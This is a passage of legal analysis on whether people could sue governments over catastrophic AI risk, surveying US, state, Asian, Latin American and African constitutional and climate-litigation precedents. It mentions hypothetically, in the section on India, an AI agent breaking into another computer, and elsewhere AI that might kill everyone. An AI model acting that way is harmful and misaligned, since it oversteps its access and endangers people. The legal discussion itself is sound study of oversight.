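In January 1982, officials in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, first heard that Randy DeShaney was hitting his son, Joshua. Over the next two years, hospital staff reported suspicious injuries three times, and a social worker who visited the home recorded more in her files. In March 1984 the father beat Joshua, then four, into a coma that left him with severe brain damage. Joshua and his mother sued the county under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law.

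The plaintiffs lost six to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989). The majority read the due process clause as a limit on government power, "not as a guarantee of certain minimal levels of safety and security". It held that the county owed Joshua DeShaney no constitutional duty merely because it knew of the danger or had promised to help. The state does owe such a duty to people it holds against their will, as in a prison or a psychiatric hospital, because they can't then look after themselves.

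This is nearly the opposite of the European rule, which requires a state to act when it knows of a real and immediate risk. The Fifth Amendment applies the same due process language to the federal government, so a claimant could prove that federal officials knew AI might kill her and did nothing, and still have no constitutional claim.

Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Wisconsin had told everyone to report child abuse to the county. Neighbours, doctors and police did so and took no further action. He thought that a state that cuts off other sources of help and then provides none is partly responsible for the resulting harm. Someone suing over AI development could adapt his argument if the federal government stopped the states from regulating AI and then failed to regulate it itself. But only three justices accepted the argument in 1989, and the present court is warier of rights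 that the constitution does not mention.

### When officials create the danger

The DeShaney majority also remarked that the county had played no part in creating the dangers Joshua faced. Federal appeals courts, not the Supreme Court, used that remark to develop an exception called the state-created danger doctrine (*Reviving DeShaney*, 2022). The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, declined to adopt it in 2023 (Ninth Circuit dissent, 2023). The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and most of the West, applies it more broadly than any other circuit, according to Steiner's *Beware of the Dangers of the State-Created Danger Doctrine* (2025). In October 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case on whether the doctrine is valid at all (SCOTUSblog, *Estate of Te’Juan Johnson v. Rakes*).

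Even in the Ninth Circuit, a claimant has to show that officials did something that exposed her to an actual, "particularized" danger she would not otherwise have faced. She must also show that the injury was foreseeable and that the officials were deliberately indifferent to a known or obvious danger.

The closest precedent for a challenge to government promotion of AI is *Sinclair v. City of Seattle*, which arose from a street protest. In June 2020 the Seattle police abandoned a station, and protesters took over about sixteen blocks around it. The city provided lighting and portable toilets, and the mayor spoke of a "summer of love". A gunman killed Horace Lorenzo Anderson, a nineteen-year-old visitor, and his mother sued the city. Judge Nelson (2023) accepted that, on the mother's account, the city had helped to create an actual danger and had been deliberately indifferent to it. She still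 lost, because the danger threatened every visitor equally and the city had done nothing directed at her son.

Federal support for AI, such as contracts and public land for data centres, could count as the kind of help that Seattle gave the protesters. Clearing a model is weaker evidence, even when officials had blocked it first, as the Commerce Department did with two of Anthropic's models. Winnebago County had also taken Joshua into temporary custody and then sent him home, and the Supreme Court thought this left him no worse off than if the county had never acted. The government could say the same about a model it blocked for three weeks. A claimant would have a better argument if officials had told hospitals or power companies that a model was safe while holding test results that suggested otherwise, since that assurance might have led people to rely on it.

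She would still have to show a particularized danger, which is nearly impossible when the feared event is human extinction. The Seventh Circuit has been more flexible. In *Reed v. Gardner* (1993), it considered a claim that police had arrested a sober driver and left the car to his drunk passenger, who then crashed into another vehicle. The court held that other motorists on that road could sue, even though the police did not know who they were. But it stressed that drunk driving is a familiar danger with a limited range and duration. The doctrine might therefore protect the patients of one federal hospital that let an unreliable AI system run its equipment, but it is poorly suited to a danger to everyone on Earth.

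### Why Juliana and Lighthiser failed

In *Juliana v. United States*, filed in Oregon in 2015, 21 young people sued the federal government, claiming a constitutional right to a climate system capable of sustaining human life. A trial judge allowed that claim to proceed in 2016, along with a claim that the government had created the danger, but the case never reached trial.

Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a claimant must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can redress. In *Juliana v. United States*, Judge Hurwitz (2020) of the Ninth Circuit wrote that the government had long promoted fossil fuels despite knowing that they could cause catastrophic climate change. As DeLuca explains in *Case Summary Juliana v United States*, the court accepted injury and causation but not redress. The plaintiffs wanted the government to prepare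 a plan, under a judge's supervision, to phase out fossil fuel emissions. Two of the three judges thought that such a plan would require too many policy decisions that belong to Congress and the president.

Judge Staton dissented. She compared the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defences against an approaching asteroid, and argued that the constitution does not permit the nation's wilful destruction. That principle would apply to extinction from AI at least as well as to climate change, which the United States would probably survive. But no appeal court has adopted it. In May 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered the trial court to dismiss the case for good, and in March 2025, when the lead plaintiff was 29, the Supreme Court ended the suit by refusing to hear it (ABA Journal's *Climate change case that 'ignited a movement' ends*).

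The same lawyers tried a narrower approach in *Lighthiser v. Trump*. The plaintiffs, 22 young people, asked a judge to block three executive orders from 2025 that promoted fossil fuels, not to order a plan. After two days of testimony in Montana, the trial judge found "overwhelming evidence" that climate change was harming them, according to Public Justice (2026), a legal group on their side. He still dismissed the case in October 2025.

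On June 2, 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal of *Lighthiser v. Trump* without deciding whether the plaintiffs had suffered an injury. They thought the link between the executive orders and any harm was too speculative, because the orders only told agencies to pursue certain policies within the law, and the agencies might have taken the same steps under other powers. For the same reason, blocking the orders might not reduce emissions. The judges also thought that supervising hundreds of agency decisions would put one trial court in charge of national energy policy, and that a declaration alone would not help the plaintiffs. *Lighthiser* therefore failed on causation as well as redress, which was the sole ground for dismissing *Juliana*.

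On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case. Clark (2026) reports in *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge of Trump energy orders* that no judge on the full court wanted to rehear it. In April, the same court threw out a challenge to the way the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discounts future harm, also for lack of standing (Adler (2026), *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis*).

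Public Justice calls *Lighthiser* the first federal appeal ruling to deny courts the power to review an unconstitutional executive order. That seems overstated. The judges objected to blocking hundreds of present and future actions at once, and observed that people normally challenge agency decisions case by case. *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump’s EPA* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that sixteen of the plaintiffs and five others brought such a challenge on November 16, 2026, asking a federal appeal court in Washington to overturn the EPA's repeal of most limits on carbon emissions from power plants.

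An AI claimant should follow that example, but she would have trouble finding a decision to challenge. The EPA had limits on power plants to repeal, but there are no federal limits on training a frontier model. She might challenge the Commerce Department's decision to let Anthropic's models return. The export-control statute exempts such decisions from the usual law on judicial review, although courts can generally still hear a claim that an official violated the Constitution. Even if she had standing, she would still have to overcome *DeShaney*, because neither climate case established the right she needs.

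### Why treaties don't fill the gap

The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to life. But the Senate attached a declaration that the covenant's rights are not self-executing, so American courts cannot enforce them unless Congress passes a law to implement them, which it has not done. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court cited the declaration when it rejected a Mexican doctor's claim over his abduction. The claimant also cannot complain to the Human Rights Committee, because the United States does not allow individuals to do so.

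She could petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which hears individual complaints against the United States under a 1948 declaration of rights. Young American climate claimants have done this and were still waiting for a response in December 2025, according to Jones Day's *American Youth Climate Litigants Take the International Stage as US Litigation Continues* (2025). The commission can only make recommendations, and the US government does not regard the declaration as binding.

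### Held v. Montana

Some state constitutions contain rights that the federal one lacks. Montana's, adopted in 1972, lists a "clean and healthful environment" among people's inalienable rights and requires the state to maintain and improve that environment for present and future generations.

Sixteen young Montanans sued the state in 2020. Before trial, Judge Kathy Seeley dismissed their request for a plan to cut emissions, for much the same reason as the federal judges in *Juliana*. But she let them challenge a provision of the Montana Environmental Policy Act that barred officials from considering greenhouse gas emissions or climate change when they reviewed projects such as coal mines. She could strike that provision down if it was unconstitutional.

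At the trial in June 2023, scientists described how warming was already affecting Montana's snow, rivers and forests. Rikki Held, the lead plaintiff, testified about drought, floods and fire on her family's ranch, and others described how wildfire smoke worsened their asthma. An expert calculated that Montana's fossil fuel economy, including fuel extracted there and burned elsewhere, was responsible for about 166 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2019. The figure was evidence against the state's argument that its contribution was trivial.

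Judge Seeley struck down the provision in August 2023, and Montana's Supreme Court affirmed her ruling 6–1 in December 2024. The court held that the right to a clean and healthful environment includes a stable climate system, and that the plaintiffs could sue even though climate change affects everyone. Under the ruling, the state cannot bar officials from considering emissions, but the ruling does not limit emissions, and officials may still approve the mine.

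An AI claimant could look for a similar law that prevents officials from acting on the danger. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is a possible example, but a weaker one than the provision in *Held*, which made officials ignore a danger. The Act forbids the state to restrict people's lawful use of computing resources unless the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Public safety is such an interest, so officials can still respond to a serious danger. Montana also has no leading AI developer to restrain.

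### Other rights in state constitutions

Hawaii, Pennsylvania and New York also protect the environment in their constitutions. Hawaii's text looks the most promising for a lawsuit over AI because it lets any person enforce the right against "any party, public or private", so a claimant could sue a developer directly. But it defines the right by reference to laws on environmental quality, and no such law concerns the control of AI models.

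A state court can oversee a long-term plan if the government agrees to one, as happened in Hawaii. Thirteen young people sued the state over emissions from transport, and in a 2024 settlement it promised to cut them to zero by 2045, with a court supervising for 20 years, according to ABC News' *A decadelong climate lawsuit saw plaintiffs grow from childhood to adulthood*. The *Juliana* majority thought such supervision was beyond a federal court's power. A government could settle an AI lawsuit in the same way if it wanted stricter rules, but would be unlikely to if it opposed them.

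Pennsylvania's clause protects clean air, pure water and the natural, scenic and historic values of the environment, and makes the state a trustee of public natural resources. New York's, added in 2021, promises everyone clean air and water and "a healthful environment". A creative lawyer might argue that no environment is healthful if an AI could kill everyone in it. In 2024, however, a New York appeal court refused to let residents use the clause to force the state to act against a private landfill that they could smell. A suit over future AI models, whose harm has not yet occurred, would very probably fail too.

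All these clauses could apply to a data centre that pollutes the air or drains a river. A claimant might delay a training run by challenging the permit for the data centre's gas turbines. But the developer could comply by switching to cleaner power, which would not make the model any less dangerous.

California matters most because several leading developers have their headquarters there. Article I of its constitution lists "pursuing and obtaining safety, happiness, and privacy" among people's inalienable rights. Californians can enforce the right to privacy against companies, so a claimant could argue that the right to safety, which appears in the same sentence, can be enforced against them too.

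The history is against her. Voters added privacy in 1972, and the state's supreme court relied on the official ballot arguments, which had warned about data collection by businesses as well as government. The reference to safety dates from 1849 and has no comparable explanation. In *Leger v. Stockton Unified School District* (1988), a pupil whom an outsider had attacked in a school toilet relied on a more specific constitutional right, the right to safe schools. An appeal court held that the clause stated a principle without rules for applying it, so he could not claim damages under it, although he could sue for negligence. The reference to safety would therefore be more useful as support for a nuisance or negligence claim than as a claim of its own.

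### Free speech

The First Amendment limits court orders as well as legislation, so developers can invoke it against any of these claims. Federal appeal courts have accepted since about 2000 that source code can be protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is less clear that this protects a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, since nobody can read them as an argument. A model's answers look more like speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to treat a chatbot's output as protected at an early stage of a suit by the mother of a boy who had killed himself.

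The best reply is that a court can regulate what software does regardless of what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order addressed the program's function. An order to test a model before training continues, or to keep it from accessing outside computers, would fit that reasoning well, especially if the developer uses the model only internally.

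An order requiring a developer to publish its estimate of catastrophic risk might be among the more vulnerable to challenge, even though it is one of the mildest. Courts are suspicious of rules that make companies speak, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and moderate hate speech. A developer could make the same objection to this order. The claimant could avoid much of the problem by asking instead for factual test results or a confidential report to a regulator.

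### Federal pre-emption

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, including a state constitution. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so developers would have to point to a federal statute, or a valid federal action under one, that conflicts with the claim.

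A claimant could cite *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), in which a man sued the maker of a boat engine after its propeller killed his wife. The Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards and decided against it, but the Supreme Court held unanimously that this did not bar a claim under state law. Federal inaction on AI would not bar such a claim either, and the June 2026 order on access to new models expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. This argument is weaker for exports and military work, where the federal government has already acted and states have little authority.

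A pending climate case may change the law in this area. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing oil companies under state law for the cost of climate damage. The companies argue that federal environmental law and the federal government's role in foreign affairs override the state-law claims (Fawbush, *U.S. Supreme Court Will Hear Arguments in Boulder Climate Change Accountability Suit*, 2026). The Supreme Court heard the case on October 5, 2026 (PBS News, *Supreme Court hears case on holding energy companies liable for climate change*, 2026). If the companies win because of federal environmental law, AI developers will gain little, since Congress has passed no comparable statute on frontier AI. A ruling based on foreign affairs would help them much more, because they could point to competition with China.

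### Harm shared by everyone

A defendant in federal court would also argue that a danger to all humanity gives no individual standing. But the Supreme Court said in *FEC v. Akins* (1998) that a widely shared harm can support standing if it is concrete. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would have more difficulty showing that the harm is likely enough.

The Large Hadron Collider was also challenged in Hawaii, where two men who thought it might destroy the Earth sued the federal government in 2008 for helping to pay for it. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit held that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury, and that the government did not control the collider. A claimant worried about AI has much better evidence, and the federal government has far more control over companies in California than over a laboratory near Geneva. But she would still have to show a substantial risk to herself.

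Her best authority may be *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), about a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. A federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group sue over a lifetime risk of about 1 in 200,000 per person, because two to four of its roughly half a million members could expect to develop skin cancer. Most published estimates of extinction risk from AI are much higher. But scientists had calculated the cancer risk from measured effects of ultraviolet light. A year later, the same court also began to require a substantial probability of harm, not merely an increase in risk.

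Article III does not bind state courts, so a claimant could avoid the problem by suing in one, as the plaintiffs in *Held* did. If the developer moved the case to federal court and the judge found that the claimant lacked Article III standing, the judge would normally have to send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it.

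## Bringing the claim in Latin America, Asia and Africa

Constitutions in parts of Latin America, Asia and Africa are more generous to claimants than the US Constitution, in which federal judges find almost no government duty to protect people from private harm. Many of these constitutions were written after colonial rule, military government or apartheid, and their drafters wanted ordinary people to be able to take the state to court.

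South Africa's constitution lets anyone sue in the public interest, and India's Supreme Court has accepted letters from prisoners as petitions. Several constitutions also contain an enforceable right to a healthy environment. India's does not, but its judges read the right to life to include clean air and water. Some courts let plaintiffs sue on behalf of future generations, as the Philippine Supreme Court did in 1993 when children challenged logging licences. Judges may also keep a case open after ruling and make officials report on their progress. Indian lawyers call this a continuing mandamus, and one such case, about forests, has run since 1995.

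A claimant challenging frontier AI development would therefore get a hearing more easily in these courts than in Strasbourg, but whether she would get a useful order is less certain.

### South Korea and the right to resist extinction

The South Korean climate case combined four complaints, and one claimant was still a foetus when the lawyers filed. Nineteen members of a youth group filed the first complaint. According to Common Dreams (2024), they pleaded a right to "resist against human extinction" alongside more familiar rights, such as the right to life.

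In August 2024, the Constitutional Court of Korea (2024) mentioned the right to resist extinction but did not rule on it. The judges thought the right to a healthy environment was closest to the dispute and already covered threats to life, so they examined only that right. A claimant challenging AI development could not cite the case as recognising a right to resist extinction, though the court did not reject such a right either.

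The judges asked whether the state had taken at least minimum measures that were appropriate and effective. They said a court should answer that question in technical fields from "scientific facts" and "international standards". They upheld the 2030 target, a 40 percent cut in emissions from 2018, under this test. The claimants had calculated that South Korea would use up its carbon budget for 1.5 degrees by about 2025 if countries shared the world's budget according to population, or by about 2032 if they shared it according to current emissions. The judges replied that no method of sharing the budget had undisputed international support, and that no South Korean institution had published a calculation widely accepted enough for a court to cite.

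The judges rejected the law's treatment of 2031 to 2049 because it contained no figures for those years. The government had to review its targets every five years, but the judges expected short-term pressure from industry to slow each revision. They were also stricter than usual, because they reasoned that elected politicians may struggle to deal with climate change when the future generations who will suffer most from it cannot vote. Courts should therefore check such legislation more closely, in their view. This reasoning would apply to AI with hardly any change.

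Another part of the complaint failed by a single vote. The government's 2018 figure of 727.6 million tonnes counted emissions before subtracting what forests absorb, while its 2030 target of 436.6 million counted them after. If it had subtracted in both years, the 2018 figure would have been 686.3 million and the cut only 36.4 percent. Five of the nine judges thought the government's method unconstitutional, but a complaint needs six votes. A government that announced a cap on training compute and then left post-training out of the count would invite the same objection.

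South Korean law also offers ways around the problem that AI is not an environmental hazard. The court repeated that a healthy environment includes artificial surroundings, as it had said in 2019 when it faulted parliament for setting no noise limits on election loudspeakers. It also treated climate damage as a kind of disaster, and Article 34(6) of the constitution directs the state to prevent disasters and protect citizens from them. An AI catastrophe would be a disaster even if it did not harm the environment. The state's duty also covers harm that private parties cause.

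A claimant would even have a statute to challenge. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models trained above a compute threshold. But it lets the government set that threshold by decree, and the government chose 10^26 FLOP. In the climate case, the court said that parliament must settle fundamental matters itself. It allowed the government to choose the exact target for 2030, but the statute in that case set a minimum of 35 percent, and the AI Basic Act sets no comparable bound. A complaint against a statute must normally be filed within a year of the statute taking effect, so the deadline for a direct challenge would probably be January 2027.

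The claimant would still need scientific facts and international standards, and far fewer of both exist for AI than for climate change. At best, she might win an order requiring parliament to write the threshold into the law. That would change who sets the threshold but wouldn't necessarily make it stricter.

Parliament's response to the climate ruling suggests a better request. International IDEA describes a deliberative poll in early 2026 in which about 300 randomly selected citizens discussed the new targets and recommended earlier cuts to avoid shifting the burden to later generations. A claimant could ask for a similar exercise on AI. A judge could learn from it how much risk the public is willing to accept, though it would not establish how large the risk is.

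Success in Seoul may not be repeated elsewhere in East Asia. In December 2025, about 450 people set out to sue Japan's government over climate change, asking for 1,000 yen each. A Kyoto University scholar who follows such cases thought they were unlikely to win, according to SpaceDaily's *Japan faces lawsuit over 'unconstitutional' climate inaction* (2025).

### India's new right and its reluctant judges

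India's leading climate ruling arose from a dispute over the great Indian bustard, a critically endangered bird that often dies by flying into power lines. In 2021 the Supreme Court restricted overhead lines across about 99,000 square kilometres. The government wanted solar and wind farms on much of that land and asked the court to reconsider.

In *M.K. Ranjitsinh v. Union of India* (March 2024), three judges withdrew the blanket restriction on power lines and asked an expert committee to work out where lines could go. They also announced a right to be free from the adverse effects of climate change. Verfassungsblog's *India's New Constitutional Climate Right* (2024) explains that the judges derived this right from the constitutional rights to life and equality.

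*A Breath of Fresh Air* (Chhapolia, 2025) calls the ruling a landmark. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Constitutionalising Climate Action* describes it as a strong basis for challenging laws, but says the new right is broad and later cases will have to clarify it. In this case, however, the right helped the government, because it supported loosening an order that obstructed solar power. The judges ordered no emission cuts. The India Forum (2024) argues that balancing the objectives the court named will require legislation.

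The judges' method would still help someone suing over AI. They derived a new right from the right to life, which covers any source of danger, so the claimant would not have to present AI as an environmental problem.

Indian petitioners have repeatedly asked the courts to regulate AI, with little success. A petition quoted in an order of the Supreme Court of India (2025) asked for a national AI authority under a retired Supreme Court judge and quarterly audits of AI platforms' algorithms. The court did not create the authority.

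The lawyer Aarati Sah filed the petition that came closest to addressing catastrophic AI risk, asking for a national authority to license powerful AI models. The Daily Guardian's *Policing Deepfakes* (2025) reports that the court closed the case on December 4, 2025, because the government had published draft rules. According to the order, quoted in Live Law's *'Govt Already Addressing Misuse Of AI-Generated Content'*, Meta's lawyers told the judges about the draft. Those rules concerned deepfakes and would not have required licences for powerful models. A government may therefore be able to end a broad AI case in India by pointing to a narrow measure.

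The August 2026 petition that prompted the remark "We are not experts" was about the government's own use of AI (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*). The petitioner, Narendra Kumar Goswami, originally wanted an expert committee, binding guidelines, independent bias audits and a new statute. According to The Pioneer, he told the judges he was pressing only for a list of the high-risk systems that ministries used or planned to use. The judges did not order that either. This is a bad sign for claimants who hope to win at least an order for information, because the government could have drawn up the list without settling any policy.

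The court has also refused to issue a judicial order regulating AI use in the courts. The Pioneer's *SC declines PIL on regulating AI use in judiciary, seeks suggestions* reports that the court preferred to deal with the problem administratively.

The Delhi High Court has done a little more in a case about deepfakes. One of its orders reproduces a status report in which the government says it is acting "in a timely and effective manner". The report includes a 2023 memorandum setting up an advisory group on AI regulation. The process resembles a continuing mandamus, though so far the court seems to have obtained mostly documents.

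Indian judges have been much bolder about other technologies. In 1998 the Supreme Court ordered Delhi's whole bus fleet to switch to natural gas, and the fleet switched over the next few years. Gas-powered buses already existed, and people in Delhi could see the smoke from the old ones. An AI claimant would need to ask for something nearly as concrete, such as a duty to report incidents in which an AI agent breaks into another computer.

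### Colombia's ten-week climate case

In January 2018, 25 children and young adults used a tutela to sue the Colombian government over deforestation in the Amazon. They lost in the first court, but on April 5 the Supreme Court of Justice ruled in their favour. The case took about ten weeks, while *Urgenda* took six years. If an AI case moved as quickly, the ruling would still concern the models in the original complaint.

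The judges reasoned that people alive today owe duties to later generations, who will need the same forests and climate, and that these duties limit what people may do now. They declared the Colombian Amazon a holder of rights. They gave the government four months to produce a plan against deforestation and five to draw up an "intergenerational pact" with the claimants, scientists and affected communities. They also ordered towns in the region to revise their land-use plans. But the government took few meaningful measures afterwards.

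Someone challenging AI development would struggle to bring a tutela, because it requires a concrete threat to the claimant's own rights. The young claimants in the deforestation case could point to trees already cut down, and the government's own scientists had measured the losses and linked them to warming.

Colombia's Constitutional Court has dealt with AI in a narrower setting, after a judge in Cartagena asked ChatGPT about an autistic boy's right to free treatment and quoted the answers in his ruling. In 2024 the court found no breach of due process, but told the council that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines on AI. Colombian judges were willing to order rules for AI in a field they knew well, but have not taken a comparable step on the development of AI models.

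### The Inter-American Court's climate opinion

Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights what states must do about the climate emergency, and the court published its answer, advisory opinion OC-32/25, in July 2025. The court expects national judges across the region to take its interpretations into account, although the opinion is not binding in the way a judgment is. Colombian judges often do so.

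The court derived a right to a healthy climate from the right to a healthy environment. It said states must use "enhanced" due diligence to prevent climate harm because the danger is so grave. They must identify the risks thoroughly, act on the best available science, set binding targets, supervise companies and keep checking the results. They must apply the precautionary principle once there are plausible signs of serious or irreversible damage. The court also wanted national judges to apply rules on standing and evidence flexibly, so that claimants are not shut out by requirements they can't meet.

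This list would be very useful to a claimant in an AI case if it applied to AI. Every item except the binding targets could apply to AI almost unchanged, and a judge could verify most of them without a measurable limit on the risk. But the court based the list on environmental rights. A Colombian judge could reason that the right to life demands the same care about any comparably grave danger, but the court did not say so in its opinion.

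In the most far-reaching passage, a divided court held that international law absolutely prohibits human conduct that could irreversibly upset the balance of the ecosystem on which life depends. It gave this prohibition the same rank as the bans on slavery and genocide, from which no treaty can release a state. The prohibition would cover an AI system that wrecked the biosphere, but it might not cover one that killed every human being and left ecosystems intact, which is an odd result for a human rights court. A claimant could therefore argue that the prohibition must protect people at least as well as ecosystems. She would still have to prove that a particular activity could do such damage, and few judges would want to be the first to apply the rule to software.

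The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' earlier opinion OC-23/17 would let a claimant invoke these duties from abroad. But neither the United States nor Canada accepts the court's jurisdiction, and no country that does has a leading AI developer.

### South Africa

South Africa has a stronger line of cases than Kenya, and its constitution suits someone suing over AI better than most. It gives everyone the right to an environment that is not harmful to their health or well-being, the right to have that environment protected for present and future generations, and the right to be free from violence "from either public or private sources". In *Carmichele* (2001), a woman sued because police and prosecutors had let a man with a record of sexual violence go free before his trial, and he then attacked her. The Constitutional Court held that the state can have a positive duty to protect people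 in such cases. The US Supreme Court reached nearly the opposite result on similar facts in *DeShaney*.

The most useful climate ruling concerns the South African government's plan for 1,500 megawatts of new coal-fired capacity, which three environmental groups, including the African Climate Alliance, challenged. In December 2024 the High Court in Pretoria set the plan aside because officials could not show that they had properly considered the harm to children, whose interests the constitution calls paramount. The judge did not need a carbon budget to decide this. Someone challenging a government decision on AI, such as buying a model to run part of the electricity grid, could make the same argument if the government's records contained no assessment of what would happen when the model failed.

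South African judges have also required the state to set up an independent institution. In *Glenister* (2011), a businessman challenged parliament's decision to replace an anti-corruption unit with a police unit that politicians could influence. The Constitutional Court held, by five votes to four, that protecting people's rights required an adequately independent body, and gave parliament 18 months to correct the law. The majority relied heavily on anti-corruption treaties that South Africa had ratified. If South Africa joined the Council of Europe's AI convention, which calls for independent oversight, a claimant could argue for an AI regulator in much the same way. Until then, a court would have to base any duty to create a regulator on the constitution alone.

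### Weak enforcement and distant developers

Environmental clauses have limits, but the Indian right to life, the South Korean disaster clause and the South African right to be free from violence could all apply to AI. Enforcement is a more serious problem. In March 2022 a South African judge found that air pollution in the coal region east of Johannesburg violated residents' rights, and gave the environment minister twelve months to make regulations. The regulations did not appear until August 2024. The following spring, the government exempted several of the state power company's coal plants from emission limits for up to five years. Residents can at least measure air pollution, but if a government neglected an order to supervise AI developers, the public might not find out until something went wrong.

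The greatest obstacle is that these courts have little power over the leading AI companies. South Africa and Colombia have no frontier developers. India has so many AI users that its government could make safety tests a condition of market access, but that would not stop a Californian company from training a model. South Korea has capable developers, though their models trail the leading American and Chinese ones. Its government supplies some of these developers with computing power, which would help a claimant show state involvement.

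South Korea's main influence is over hardware. Samsung and SK hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that feed data to the processors used for training AI models. The most advanced AI processors would be useless without it. A South Korean claimant could bring a case like the Dutch foundation's hypothetical one, asking whether her government considers catastrophic AI risk when it decides which chip exports to restrict.

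Her case would be weaker than the Dutch one. The American company Micron also makes this memory, whereas ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines. Semiconductors are South Korea's largest export, and a halt would anger the United States, which the country relies on for its defence. The Constitutional Court deferred to the government's diplomatic judgment even on the 2030 climate target. It would almost certainly defer here too, although it might still require the government to show that it had considered the danger.

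### China

China has leading developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, but its courts offer no comparable route. Chinese judges cannot strike down a law for violating the constitution, because the power to interpret the constitution belongs to a committee of the national legislature. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court let a woman rely on her constitutional right to education in a suit against a classmate who had stolen her identity to go to college. But the court withdrew that ruling in 2008 and later instructed judges not to base judgments on the constitution.

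In China, registered environmental groups can sue polluters, and prosecutors can sue both polluters and government agencies in the public interest. But prosecutors work under the leadership of the Communist Party and are unlikely to challenge its policy on AI. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it, so the Human Rights Committee cannot hear complaints against it. The Chinese government does regulate AI in detail, and requires many public chatbots to register before launch. A citizen who thinks these rules are too weak to prevent a catastrophe can write to the authorities but cannot ask a judge to order stronger ones.
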